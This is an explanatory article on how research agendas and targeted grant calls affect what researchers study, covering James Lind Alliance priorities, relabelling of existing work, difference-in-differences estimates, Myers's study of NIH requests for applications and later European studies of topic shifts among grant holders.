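# How research agendas redirect funding, and how often they change what researchers do

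## Research agendas, grant calls and how redirection is measured

A research agenda is a published document that sets out the problems a field or funder should work on. Governments, charities, learned societies, patient groups and individual scientists all write them. Most hope to get researchers to do work they would not otherwise have done, but it is hard to tell whether an agenda has had this effect. Funders may ignore it. Applicants may use its terms to describe work they had already planned. The field may also have been moving in that direction already, in which case the agenda may later be credited with a change it only described.

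Some agendas list a community's priorities. In Britain the James Lind Alliance, founded in 2003, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on a "Top 10" of unanswered questions about a condition, and then has to persuade funders to act on it. Others are a funder's plan for its own programme. The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, for example, picks two or three areas a year and invites proposals on them. An agenda can also be one author's list of problems with no budget, like the 23 problems that the mathematician David Hilbert began presenting in 1900.

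Funders usually act on an agenda through a grant competition. In a targeted call, the funder chooses the topic and researchers compete to work on it. In an open call, researchers propose their own topics. The terms vary by country. Targeted calls are also called "thematic", "directed" or "request for applications" (RFA), and open calls are also called "response-mode" or "investigator-initiated". Some cases fall in between. For example, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) posted *Advancing "Science of Science" Research to Understand and Strengthen the Biomedical Research Ecosystem* (2026) as a "Highlighted Topic", but said it was not a funding opportunity. Anyone interested had to apply through the agency's existing broad competitions.

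### From the document to the work

For an agenda to change research, people have to find a budget and write a call. Researchers have to write proposals that fit the call, a panel has to pick those proposals, and the winners have to do roughly what they described. For the change to last, they also have to stay with the topic after the grant ends, which is what persistence means here.

Influence can stop at any of these points. For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 people who between them knew 25 of the Alliance's partnerships. Interviewees said that seven years after patients and clinicians agreed priorities for Lyme disease, no British research had addressed any of them. In another case, a funder issued a call without talking to anyone from the partnership, and the call was "so badly worded that no one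 could put a research ...". Some calls on Top 10 topics drew a poor response, and people concluded that researchers lacked the skills, capacity or will.

Funders can also misread or narrow a priority, and occasionally someone corrects this. One partnership wanted to know how parenting styles affect the treatment of young people with mental health problems, but funders thought the question was about parents who were ill themselves. In another case, a public funder responded to a priority on continence in disabled children by commissioning a survey of health service practice. Parents pointed out that the survey would miss everything families do for themselves. The applicants included this in their proposal and won the funding, with two of the parents as co-investigators.

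Priorities also disappear at selection panels. *Governing Science* (Gläser and Laudel, 2016), a review of how policy affects the content of research, describes a study of patient groups who strongly influenced the design of research programmes. The groups had no part in carrying out the programmes, and their priorities disappeared at that stage.

A grant awarded for a topic does not guarantee research on that topic either. Coburn, in *Why researchers change direction*, interviewed 21 biomedical scientists and found that researchers often change direction between grant and publication, for example when an experiment fails, something unexpected turns up, or an institution moves its malaria researchers onto COVID. The effect of a grant also depends heavily on researchers' other funding. Gläser and Laudel cite a 1996 comparison of national priority programmes in which Dutch scientists, who had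 some slack in their regular funding, used the new money for additional research on the chosen topics, while Canadian scientists, who had less, used it to keep their existing work going.

One rough count, in Tatum's *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, found that 17% of 525 questions from the Alliance's Top 10 lists had led to funded research. The figure rose to 45% under a looser standard that also counted outcomes such as a funder's commissioning brief. Neither figure measures how much of the research would have happened without the lists.

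### Relabelling and translation

Relabelling means describing existing or planned work in a funder's terms without changing the work. Gläser and Laudel call it "window dressing", and they think targeted funding produces it alongside a real increase in research on the intended topics. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, similarly observe that scientists who anticipate what policymakers want adjust their proposals in content, "and definitely in terms of terminology".

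The interviews about the James Lind Alliance suggest that its priority lists change how researchers describe their work more than what they study. Researchers tended to cite a Top 10 priority to strengthen the case for a study they already meant to do, and Staley and colleagues heard no reports of anyone changing plans to take one up. The evidence is thin because only three interviewees were outside researchers who had worked with a list, though they are the people one would most expect to have changed course. Some interviewees also worried about applicants gaming the system by presenting a favourite idea as part of a broad priority.

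Rewording a project to fit a call can be honest. If a funder calls for research on storing renewable energy, a chemist who has spent ten years studying why batteries degrade can accurately describe the same experiments as work on the lifetime of grid storage. This is honest translation, because the work bears on the funder's problem and the new wording shows how. A colleague who studies crystal growth and just adds a paragraph about renewable energy has relabelled the work. The funder gets relevant research from the battery chemist and little from the crystallographer, but neither has changed direction. The battery chemist may now do more of the same work, which could be all the funder wanted. In AI research, "safetywashing" means presenting work as safety research when it mainly advances general capability or reputation.

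Gläser and Laudel argue that even willing researchers have to translate a funder's signal into a problem that they can solve with the equipment, knowledge and collaborators they have, and that their own scientific community cares about. This translation can also change the work itself, and the resulting project often matches the funder's intention only in part.

### What one can measure

Money is the easiest part of redirection to measure. In a portfolio analysis, researchers classify everything a funder supports to see how the spending is distributed and how that changes. Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance…*, sorted 452 grants worth nearly £113 million against the 23 priorities of a partnership on children's cancer. Every grant fitted at least one priority, but 365 of them, worth £94.2 million, fitted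 a single question on finding effective and kinder treatments, which is so broad that most treatment research would fit it. Five priorities received no funding, including a better experience of being in hospital, which children had ranked first.

The zeros are much more informative than the £94.2 million, because they show where the list has had no visible effect on spending. Some of the £94.2 million was awarded before the list existed, since the grants date from January 2020 onwards and the partnership launched its survey to collect questions that year. Detecting influence would require the spending pattern from before the agenda and some idea of how it was already changing.

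Redirection can also be measured from the titles, abstracts and keywords of proposals, or from a tick-box where applicants claim to address a priority. Some charities already count those ticks. Applicants can easily change what they write or tick, so these measures respond quickly to a new agenda but are weak evidence about the research itself.

Publications come closer to showing what researchers do. The usual measure is topic similarity, a score for how closely a researcher's papers match the text or subject terms of a call. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, computed it with latent semantic analysis. They tabulated which words occur in which papers, gave rare words more weight, and compressed the table into 200 dimensions that correspond roughly to topics. They then scored how close each paper's title and abstract were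 to the text of the call, and averaged the scores for each researcher and year.

Papers appear years after the decisions behind them, and abandoned projects leave no trace in publications. Averages can also hide change. If a grant winner writes several papers on the call's topic and hires people who write just as many on something else, the average may show no movement. A score computed from abstracts still partly measures vocabulary, so it counts some relabelled work as a change of topic. One way round this is to define topics by who cites whom, as *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges* does. Long interviews and observation in laboratories get closest to the content of research, but Gläser and Laudel see no way yet to combine such cases into an account of a whole field.

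### A worked example

Suppose a foundation issues a targeted call on cheap water filters, and we score topic similarity from 0 to 100. The numbers here are invented.

| Group | Earlier period | Just before the call | After the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 33 | 40 | 52 |
| Rejected applicants | 31 | 38 | 47 |
| Non-applicants | 26 | 30 | 34 |

After the call, winners score 18 points higher than non-applicants, but they were already 10 points ahead before it. Non-applicants also rose by 4 points, perhaps because filters were becoming more popular, so we can't credit the foundation with the winners' whole rise of 12 points.

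The difference-in-differences method deals with both problems. Write the average similarity S of group g in period t as

S(g,t) = a(g) + b(t) + effect

where a(g) is the group's own fixed level, b(t) is whatever moves everyone in that period, and the effect is present only for the treated group after the call. Subtracting "before" from "after" within a group cancels a(g). Subtracting one group's change from the other's cancels b(t). What remains is the estimate:

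effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Winners and rejected applicants both wrote proposals, but only the winners got the money, so comparing them estimates the funding effect, the change in research caused by winning, at (52 − 40) − (47 − 38) = 3 points. Comparing rejected applicants with non-applicants gives (47 − 38) − (34 − 30) = 5 points, a first estimate of the application effect, the change caused by preparing a proposal whether or not it wins. Such an effect is plausible because people who write a proposal read up on the topic, develop ideas and find partners, and afterwards they may pursue a cheaper version or take the idea to another funder. Comparing only winners with non-applicants would give 8 points, with no way to separate the two effects.

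The cancelling works only if the groups would have moved in parallel without the call. Before the call, both groups of applicants were already rising by 7 points, while non-applicants rose by 4. The extra 3 points are selection, because people already moving towards a topic are the ones who apply for money in it. If that drift would have continued, only 2 of the 5 points come from applying. The winners' rise of 12 then splits into 4 points from general fashion, 3 from selection, 2 from applying and 3 from the money.

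Researchers try to remove selection effects by matching each applicant with a non-applicant of similar seniority, output and past closeness to the topic. They also test whether the two groups' research was moving in parallel before the call. This helps, but the matching relies on published papers, so it misses scientists who turned to the topic too recently to have published on it. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, found in Swedish data that rejected applicants moved towards the call's topic about as fast as winners, and they say they have not definitively separated the effect of treatment from selection. An older study of NIH calls, which they summarise, found that the scientists who applied had already worked on the topic.

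Rejected applicants often find money elsewhere, so comparing them with winners measures the effect of winning this particular grant, which may be far smaller than the effect of having money at all. Non-applicants can also read the call, and if it moves them towards the topic, comparing applicants with them underestimates the effect of applying.

### What "how often" would require

Estimates like these cover one call or one funder. Measuring how often agendas change research would require a list of all agendas, including forgotten ones, and a fixed standard for what counts as change. Changing the standard moved Tatum's figure from 17% to 45% on the same 525 questions.

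A full list of research agendas would be very long. *Ethics and health research priority setting* cites a review that extracted 2,145 research priorities from 116 documents by technical programmes at the World Health Organization's headquarters between 2002 and 2017. The systematic review *How Are Health Research Priorities Set in Low and Middle Income Countries?* found 91 separate reported exercises. The James Lind Alliance is unusual in having a recognisable set to count. Crocker, Moore and colleagues report in *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* that more than 150 of its partnerships have published priorities.

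Studying only the agendas people remember overstates how often agendas change what researchers do, because people are more likely to remember agendas that had an effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 agendas changed what researchers did. People remember 8 of those 10, and 8 of the 90 that changed nothing, perhaps because a famous person wrote them. Anyone who studies only those 16 will find that half of them worked, when the true rate is one in ten.

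Even that half may be an overestimate, since an agenda can become famous because its author saw early where a field was going. This is another selection effect, among agendas instead of applicants. Better data on the famous agendas would help with this problem, but it would not make up for the lack of data on the 84 agendas that nobody examined.

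## Targeted calls at the US National Institutes of Health

The NIH's open calls are broad standing competitions. Its main targeted call, the request for applications, is a one-time competition. According to NIH's *Choosing the Appropriate Funding Instrument and Funding Mechanism*, the agency sets aside money for a certain number of awards under each request. It also publishes program announcements, which name areas of interest but generally have no money set aside.

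Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how willing scientists are to change direction for money. Targeted calls differ from open competitions in who judges the proposals as well as in topic. Myers explains that in an open competition, a review group organised by science, such as bacterial pathogenesis, scores each application, which then competes for money within an institute organised by disease, such as the National Cancer Institute. For a targeted call, the agency convenes a separate panel. Scientists who fail in an open competition can revise the proposal and enter again, but those who fail in a targeted call can resubmit only through an open competition.

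NIH staff gave Myers two reasons for issuing targeted calls. One is political, since members of Congress regularly ask for research on particular topics in the annual spending bills, and their offices follow up with phone calls and visits. The other is that staff want to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency has no active grants. Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, also wanted to use the calls to support risky work that ordinary reviewers might mark down, as well as coordinated programs that nobody would propose unprompted.

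NIH calls tend to be broader than the congressional requests behind them. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, the appropriations report listed the virus as a requested topic. The NIH call that covered a Zika vaccine was for "Countermeasures Against Select Pathogens" and also covered antimicrobial-resistant bacteria and other emerging viruses, so a microbiologist with no interest in Zika could have applied.

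### Who applies

Myers counted roughly 140,000 scientists as potential applicants, of whom about 16,000 apply to the NIH in a given year. Myers's main analysis covers 20.2 million pairs of one scientist and one targeted call. The scientist applied to the call in about 5.5 of every 10,000 pairs, or about 11,000 times.

To measure how far each call was from a scientist's existing work, Myers compared its stated objectives with the abstracts of the scientist's earlier papers. The comparison used the algorithm that suggests related articles on PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. For two documents a and b, the score is

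Sim(a,b) = Σ w(j,a) × w(j,b), where w(j,x) = λ(j,x) × √(1/f(j))

Here j indexes topics, f(j) is how common topic j is across all documents, and λ(j,x) rises with how often the topic's terms occur in document x. Two documents therefore score highly when both often use the same rare terms. For example, sharing "chimerism" raises the score much more than sharing "cell" does.

Myers also used Medical Subject Headings, the standard terms the National Library of Medicine uses to index papers, but only to compare whole subjects that calls had targeted with those they had not. Software can assign these terms to the text of a call. For one call on the human microbiome, it assigned "Metagenomics" and "Biofilms", but also the less helpful "Goals" and "Bias".

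The model treats applying as a decision with costs and benefits:

chance of applying = F(similarity) + G(money in the call) + δ × (expected rivals) + other features of the call + unobserved factors

It also gives each scientist a fixed baseline, so that people who apply for everything do not distort the result.

The number of rivals a scientist expected is hard to observe because the records show only how many people applied. Some calls are also popular for reasons missing from the data, so a simple regression would make competition appear to attract applicants. Myers therefore predicted each scientist's probability of applying from the call's features and its similarity to the scientist's work, then summed the probabilities for everyone else to estimate how many rivals that scientist would expect. This works only if other scientists' closeness to the topic affects a scientist's decision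 through competition alone. The assumption fails if scientists hear about the call from close colleagues, though applicants who spoke to Myers did not suggest that this mattered.

Similarity had the largest effect. In a version of the model that compares each call with the scientist's most similar paper from the previous five years, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, which is more than three times the average chance. The same increase in money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000, and the same increase in expected competition lowered it by 4.8 in 10,000. Myers also tried several other ways of scoring similarity. In the versions that use standard deviations, the effect of similarity was about three to nine times that of money.

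The effect of similarity to a call also rises very steeply at the top. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the published results, put the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity at roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. A scientist at the 80th percentile is still very unlikely to apply.

### The price of a small move

Myers divided the effect of similarity by the effect of money and estimated that a scientist would need about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work.

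Myers illustrates how small one standard deviation is with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in the same animals. An average next project, one standard deviation further away, would be a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, also in rhesus monkeys. The fourfold price is for moving from the dengue vaccine to the simian one. A new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses would be another standard deviation away.

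Suppose the virologist expects a one-in-five chance of winning $400,000 a year for the dengue project. The odds are invented, but the award is close to the average first-year award in Myers's data. Expected funding is 0.2 × $400,000 = $80,000 a year, so the simian project would have to offer $320,000. A funder could get there in several ways:

| Chance of winning | Award per year | Expected funding per year |
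|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.6 million | $320,000 |
| 40% | $800,000 | $320,000 |
| 80% | $400,000 | $320,000 |

In practice the funder would pay even more per scientist moved, because it can't offer the higher award only to those who need persuading. Suppose it makes 20 awards of $1.6 million a year, and 15 of the winners would have applied for $400,000 because they already work on the topic. The funder then spends an extra $24 million a year to move five people, or $4.8 million a year each. The larger awards would also attract more applicants, which lowers everyone's odds and raises the cost per scientist moved further.

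The actual premium on targeted awards was far smaller. Myers found that targeted awards were about 8% larger than open ones in the same research area and period, or roughly $160,000 over the life of a $1.9 million grant. When the same scientist had won both kinds, the targeted award was about 22% larger in its first year and 12% larger over its life. Differences of this size might sway scientists whose work was already close to the topic, but by Myers's estimates they would not attract many from further away.

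The premium in expected funding is some evidence that scientists are reluctant to change topic. If they weren't, more of them would apply to targeted calls until the added competition eliminated the premium. A lasting premium means that applicants dislike something about these calls. Having to change topic is the obvious explanation, but a short deadline or an awkward format would also produce a premium.

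Myers's estimates changed between versions. The abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase in funds needed for a shift of one standard deviation at fourfold, or "an extra $1 million per year". The published abstract gives no dollar figure and describes the amount only as substantial. The finding that similarity matters more than money is much more reliable than any particular price.

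### People who never apply

In nearly all the scientist-call pairs in the data, the scientist did not apply, so the estimated cost of getting scientists to change topics depends heavily on the assumed reason for not applying. Myers assumes that every scientist sees and considers every call. If many never read the announcements, part of the apparently high cost of changing topics is due to inattention, and better advertising would be cheaper than larger awards.

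We also don't know what the non-applicants would have proposed. For applicants, Myers could measure how similar both the call and their own proposal were to their past work. The two similarities are related but not equal, because applicants look for a part of the call that suits them. Myers fitted a curve to the applicants' data and used it to predict how far each non-applicant would have had to move from their past work. Non-applicants may have stayed away because they saw no part that suited them, in which case the curve underestimates how far they would have had to move.

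The estimate also depends on which topics the calls cover. Staff aim many calls at neglected areas, some of which are neglected because scientists find them dull or unpromising. The estimate then reflects both the difficulty of changing topic and dislike of the new one, and scientists might move to a more attractive topic for less money. Topics that come from Congress could instead make the estimate too low, since research that Myers cites found that diseases with more lobbying tend to offer more scientific opportunity. Relabelling would also make it too low, because a proposal that borrows the call's vocabulary looks like a bigger departure from the applicant's past papers than it is.

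Because the study covers proposals as well as publications, Myers can see attempts to change direction whether or not anything came of them.

### What the grants produced

Scientists who win grants would probably have published more than those who don't, even without the money. To separate the effect of the money from the quality of the scientists, Myers used the fact that the NIH reviews applications by scientific field but budgets by disease. Two proposals of about equal merit can therefore have different outcomes because one institute's money runs out sooner. Being one standard deviation further from the funding line lowered an application's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points in open competitions and 17 in targeted ones. The comparison covered 29,488 open applications and 4,949 targeted ones.

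Winning a targeted or an open grant led scientists to publish in slightly more prominent journals. In the version of the analysis with the most controls, the average impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, rose by about 7% for both kinds of grant. The difference between the two was not statistically significant in any version.

Targeted grants may lead to more papers than open ones. Myers concludes that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, and that this may more than offset the extra cost. The simple averages are consistent with this. Applicants to both kinds of competition had published about 17 papers as first or last author before the funding decision. Afterwards, applicants to targeted calls published 10.3 and applicants to open ones 9.0. These averages include applicants who were not funded, so they describe the people who apply and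 do not isolate the effect of the money.

The offset is real for a funder that counts papers per dollar, but it is a weaker argument for using targeted calls to change what scientists study. Productive scientists who apply to a targeted call might have been just as productive with an open grant, in which case the call has moved them from one competition to another without adding to what the field produces. A funder that wanted papers on a different subject also benefits from the extra papers only if they are on that subject. The draft's abstract was more cautious about the trade-off, and described the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research as "quite similar".

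Most of the evidence on whether winners stay with the topic comes from that draft. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, reported its findings that targeted grants increased publications by 16% to 24% but that many winners went back to their main interests once the award ended. Myers thought lasting change would probably need much larger and more sustained investment. A typical targeted grant lasted four years, long enough to finish a project on a new topic but perhaps not to build a career on it. Researchers in Europe have since measured persistence more directly.

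### Whether moving makes the research worse

If scientists do worse work after changing topic, a funder that redirects them gets weaker results as well as paying the premium. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less likely they were to get the result published and the smaller its effect on the market. The penalty held across fields, career stages and funding contexts. It also appeared when outside events forced the move, as when the COVID-19 pandemic drew in scientists from other areas, which suggests that it does not arise only because people change topic when their work is already going badly.

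In *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, Alnor (2026) distinguished two things a scientist may lose by moving to a new topic. Specialisation is the share of a scientist's past work that is on a topic, and experience is the amount. A postdoc whose five papers are all on heart transplantation is more specialised in it, but less experienced, than a professor who has written 25 papers on it and 25 on other things.

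Alnor measured the specialisation and experience of whole teams, using nearly a million biomedical papers. Alnor represented each paper by its medical subject terms, giving the main terms three times the weight of the others and rare terms more weight than common ones. Alnor then added up the earlier papers of everyone on a team and compared this record with the topic of the team's new paper. The new papers of more specialised teams and of more experienced teams were more likely to be among the 5% most cited, and the link was much stronger for experience.

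This is partly a problem for targeted calls, because newcomers by definition have little experience of the topic. But Alnor treats experience as belonging to a team, so a virologist who joins a group with a long record in the call's topic can draw on the group's experience. A funder might therefore lose less quality by asking newcomers to apply with people who already know the area. The study does not test this, and its results are correlations. Teams may also gain experience in a topic because their early papers on it did well.

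Older research is more divided than these two studies suggest. Alnor's review includes work by Yu and colleagues (2021), who found that physicists who changed direction more between their early and late careers gained more in citations. De Rassenfosse and colleagues (2022) split biomedical careers into three-year windows and found more citations both for researchers who concentrated on a few topics within a window and for those who changed topics between windows. However, Zeng and colleagues (2019) found that researchers who frequently switched topics received fewer citations.

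These findings are compatible if the harm comes from working on too many topics at once or leaving each too soon, while a single committed move does little damage or even helps. A targeted grant whose winners return to their old topics after four years would then be a poor arrangement, because they would put effort into learning a new area and leave about when their experience of it starts to be useful. Citations may also undervalue the work the funder wanted, because few other researchers study a neglected topic and might cite it.

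### Fewer calls since 2025

The NIH has recently moved away from targeted calls. For many years it issued 600 to 850 funding opportunities annually. Lorsch (2026), the agency's deputy director for extramural research, reports in *NIH's Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape* that the number active fell from more than 800 at the start of 2025 to fewer than 500 at the end. Not all of these were requests for applications, but Lorsch says the aim is for scientists to propose their own topics instead of fitting their work to narrow announcements. Some calls had drawn very few or no applications, as one would expect if hardly any scientists apply to do work far from their own.

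Lorsch also worries that specialised calls disadvantage early-career researchers and poorer institutions, because they are less able to change direction quickly. Myers's data are consistent with this, at least for newcomers, who made up 20% of applicants to targeted calls and 26% of applicants to open ones.

The NIH has replaced many of the calls with Highlighted Topics, the unfunded notices mentioned earlier, and had more than 30 posted by March 2026. Setting money aside had a modest effect on who applied, so ending the practice may reduce the agency's influence less than one might expect. But a highlighted topic gives scientists in other areas no financial reason to switch to it, so it will probably appeal mostly to people who already work on it.

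NIH also offers the Stephen I. Katz award to early-stage investigators for a project that changes the direction of their research, and it bars applicants from including preliminary data. Such data normally favour researchers already working on a topic, and in biomedicine they can be expensive to get, since single pieces of laboratory equipment often cost more than $100,000. The award lets scientists compete before they have made that investment. It makes changing topics easier but leaves the new direction largely up to them.

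## Targeted and open grants in Europe

Most of Myers's evidence concerns who applies for targeted money and what it would take to attract others. Four later studies in Europe looked at what happened to the research. One followed applicants to a set of Swedish calls, two followed grant holders, one in Britain and the other in Norway and Switzerland, and the last compared the European Union's health programmes with other large funders. All four used publications, but their findings differ on how much targeted grants change the research.

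### Rejected applicants moved too

The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research gave Mancuso and Broström its records of 21 targeted calls from 2011 to 2018, including unsuccessful applicants. For each call, their 2023 working paper matched the applicants with scientists in the same fields who could have applied but had not. It used "optimal full matching", which sorts people into small sets, each with at least one applicant and one non-applicant, so that the people within each set are as alike as possible. They then measured how much more similar each group's papers became to the text of the call.

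The published version reports that applicants moved further towards the call than comparable non-applicants. But Mancuso and Broström found no statistically significant difference between winners and rejected applicants. They had expected winners to move further, since winners had promised the funder a particular project and had the money to do it. Differences in how much people published after the call did not explain the result.

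This evidence suggests that winning a grant did little to change the direction of researchers' work. There may still be a modest effect that is too small to detect with 21 calls. But it is harder to explain why unsuccessful applicants changed direction at all.

An application effect or selection would explain this result equally well. Mancuso and Broström think targeted calls are especially likely to produce an application effect, because applicants often have to go beyond their established ideas and find new partners to meet the criteria. But if applicants were already moving towards the topic, both winners and losers would have kept going, and matching researchers on their published papers can't rule out a recent shift.

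If writing a proposal changes what scientists work on, a call redirects many more of them than it funds. The foundation could then increase its influence by persuading more outsiders to apply, at least until the odds of winning became too low for them to bother. If the result is entirely due to selection, the applicants would have changed direction without the call, although the grants may have let them do more.

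If applying for a grant changes what scientists study, they should start moving toward the call's topic after the call comes out. Papers appear too late to date this shift well, but conference talks, preprints and earlier grant proposals could show whether applicants had turned to the topic before they read the call. A study could also compare applicants with scientists who meant to apply but couldn't, perhaps because of illness or a late change in the eligibility rules. If those scientists moved as far as the applicants did, writing the proposal was probably not the cause.

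The cleanest test would be to invite scientists to apply at random. A funder could send personal invitations to half of a large group and later compare the whole invited half with the whole uninvited half, whether or not they applied:

effect of applying = (average move of invited − average move of uninvited) / (share of invited who applied − share of uninvited who applied)

In an invented example, 10% of the invited scientists apply and 4% of the others do, and the invited half moves 0.3 points further towards the topic on a scale from 0 to 100. The estimated effect is then 0.3 / 0.06 = 5 points for each person the invitation persuaded to apply, including any effect of the money on the few who won. This assumes that an invitation changes nothing for people who ignore it. A difference of 0.3 points would also be hard to detect, so the funder would probably have to repeat the experiment over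 many calls. Awarding the grants by lottery would give a better estimate of the effect of funding, but not of the effect of applying, because everyone in the lottery would already have applied.

Alnor cites the Swedish study, Myers's study and a British one as suggesting that targeted funding can cause researchers to shift temporarily. The Swedish study supports this only weakly, because people who got none of the funding shifted at a similar rate.

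### Leaving a topic and coming back

The British study compared people who all had grants. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) asked whether scientists with targeted grants changed their topics more than scientists with open ones, and whether they later changed back. The details and numbers below come from an earlier version of their study in Madsen's doctoral thesis, *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?* (2021).

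The grants came from two public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council. The sample had 10,475 grants, 900 of them targeted. Every grant holder had at least two papers from before the grant, two that resulted from it and two from after it.

Madsen and Nielsen matched the two kinds of grant holder on career length, discipline, earlier papers and citations, and on the size, type and funder of the grant. They used coarsened exact matching, which sorts people into bins, such as a range of career lengths, and compares only those who share the same bin for every characteristic. The matching left 5,184 grants.

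To define topics, they used a map that groups papers into 868 clusters by who cites whom. A scientist's work in each period then becomes a list of shares, one for each cluster. The similarity between two periods P and Q is

S(P,Q) = Σ P(i)Q(i) / √(Σ P(i)² × Σ Q(i)²)

where P(i) is the share of papers on topic i. The score is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the two periods have no topic in common. Suppose a chemist's papers before a grant are 80% on batteries and 20% on catalysts, and the papers from the grant are half on batteries and half on hydrogen storage. The similarity is 0.4 / √(0.68 × 0.5), or about 0.69. If the later papers are 80% on batteries and 20% on hydrogen storage, their similarity to the early work is 0.94, so the chemist has mostly gone back.

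The average scores before matching were as follows.

| Periods compared | Targeted grants | Open grants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the grant and papers from the grant | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Before the grant and after it | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Papers from the grant and after it | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Papers from targeted grants differed more from the scientist's earlier work than papers from open grants did. After matching, the gap was 0.084, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.111. For papers published after the grant, it was 0.021. A second model, designed for data with many scores of exactly 0 or 1, gave gaps of 0.055 and 0.015, and the interval for the smaller one included zero. Madsen and Nielsen also ran 72 versions of the analysis with different samples, matching methods and assumptions, which generally agreed with the main results.

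The extra shift is small and came disproportionately from scientists whose topics changed a lot. About 33% of scientists with targeted grants were in the quarter of the sample whose topics changed most during the grant, compared with 24% of those with open grants.

The return to old topics is harder to interpret. For the grant period, Madsen and Nielsen counted only papers that resulted from the grant, not the scientist's other papers. Suppose our chemist runs a large battery laboratory and wins a grant for two people to work on hydrogen storage. The grant's papers are about hydrogen and the later papers are about batteries, so the chemist seems to have left batteries and come back, even though the laboratory worked on batteries the whole time.

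Small numbers of papers add to this problem. Each paper belongs to one cluster, so a grant that produced two papers can cover at most two of the 868 topics, and will tend to look unlike a longer publication list even if the research hasn't changed. This affects both kinds of grant, so the gap between them is more reliable than the apparent return. The gap also largely remained when Madsen and Nielsen required three or five papers in each period.

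The score also doesn't show which topics researchers moved to. Madsen and Nielsen measured how far scientists moved from their own earlier work, whereas Mancuso and Broström measured closeness to the text of a call. On Madsen and Nielsen's score, a scientist who took money meant for hydrogen storage and spent it on a new kind of catalyst would count as having shifted just as much as one who did what the funder wanted.

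Some of the targeted grants were also only loosely targeted. The engineering council labelled its own grants as targeted or open until 2012, and Madsen and Nielsen used those labels. For the biotechnology council, they counted a grant as targeted if it addressed one of the council's strategic priorities, such as combating antimicrobial resistance. That council assessed all proposals by the same criteria, which included relevance to a priority. A scientist already working on bacteria could meet a priority that broad without changing their research. Including such grants would make the measured difference smaller than the effect of a narrow call. Targeted proposals to the engineering council also had consistently higher success rates, which gave applicants a reason to look for a call that fitted their existing plans.

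The published abstract reaches the same conclusions as the thesis and calls the link between targeted grants and researchers' direction "ambiguous". Matching on career and grant size still allows considerable selection bias, since researchers who apply for targeted grants may be more willing to change topic anyway. Some of these scientists may also have led several funded projects at once, which would make it hard to attribute a change to any one grant.

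Madsen and Nielsen also tested whether targeted grants lead scientists to combine the funder's topic with their own. They used the Rao-Stirling index, which rises when a scientist works on more topics, divides the work more evenly between them, or picks topics that are further apart. The two groups had nearly the same scores before, during and after their grants. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics in the papers from their grants, as one would expect from a single project.

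### The grant's papers and everything else

The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) works with funders to study how they support science. Its *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* (2026) compared principal investigators, the scientists who lead a grant, under targeted and open programmes at the Research Council of Norway and the Swiss National Science Foundation. The study looked at everything a grant holder published, which avoided part of the British problem.

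In 2025, the team described a larger dataset in *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*. It contained more than 10,000 grants from 100 targeted programmes and more than 80,000 from 70 open ones. Those totals included grants from the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, whereas the 2026 results cover only the Norwegian and Swiss funders.

RoRI's *Research funding landscape analysis*, the project's own description, reports over 4,000 topics in its classification. A researcher will have no papers on nearly all of them, so a single paper can look like a new interest. In 2025 the team therefore set out a method that estimated each researcher's tendency to publish on a topic before and after the grant, using mild prior assumptions to shrink large jumps based on very few papers. They compared the changes with those of researchers on open grants,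 because people gradually change topics whoever funds them.

RoRI found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic than open grants. Researchers in both groups changed gradually and by similar amounts. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but this difference largely disappeared in the researcher's output as a whole. A funder that reads only the papers it paid for could therefore greatly overestimate how much it had redirected research.

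For example, a hypothetical researcher publishes 20 papers in the five years before a grant, 4 of them on the funder's topic. In the next five years, the researcher publishes another 20, and 5 of those acknowledge the grant.

| | Papers on the topic that acknowledge the grant | Other papers on the topic | Total on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grant adds new work | 4 of 5 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 20 |
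| The grant pays for existing work | 4 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 20 |

The papers from the grant look the same whether the researcher has doubled their work on the topic or has moved existing work onto the grant and does exactly as much of it as before. Telling the two apart requires looking at the researcher's whole output.

Researchers can also use targeted grants to support work they prefer. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, one medical researcher described large proposals that people write to generate income, with only a small fraction of the money supporting the basic research that interests them. The papers from such a grant would satisfy the funder while the researcher's preferred work continued alongside them.

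The team's first results, from 2025, seemed more favourable to targeted funding, suggesting a "close alignment" between what the programmes targeted and what researchers published. The two results could both be right if the grants went mostly to people who already worked on the topic, as one would expect from Myers's switching costs. Their papers would closely match the programme both before and after the grant.

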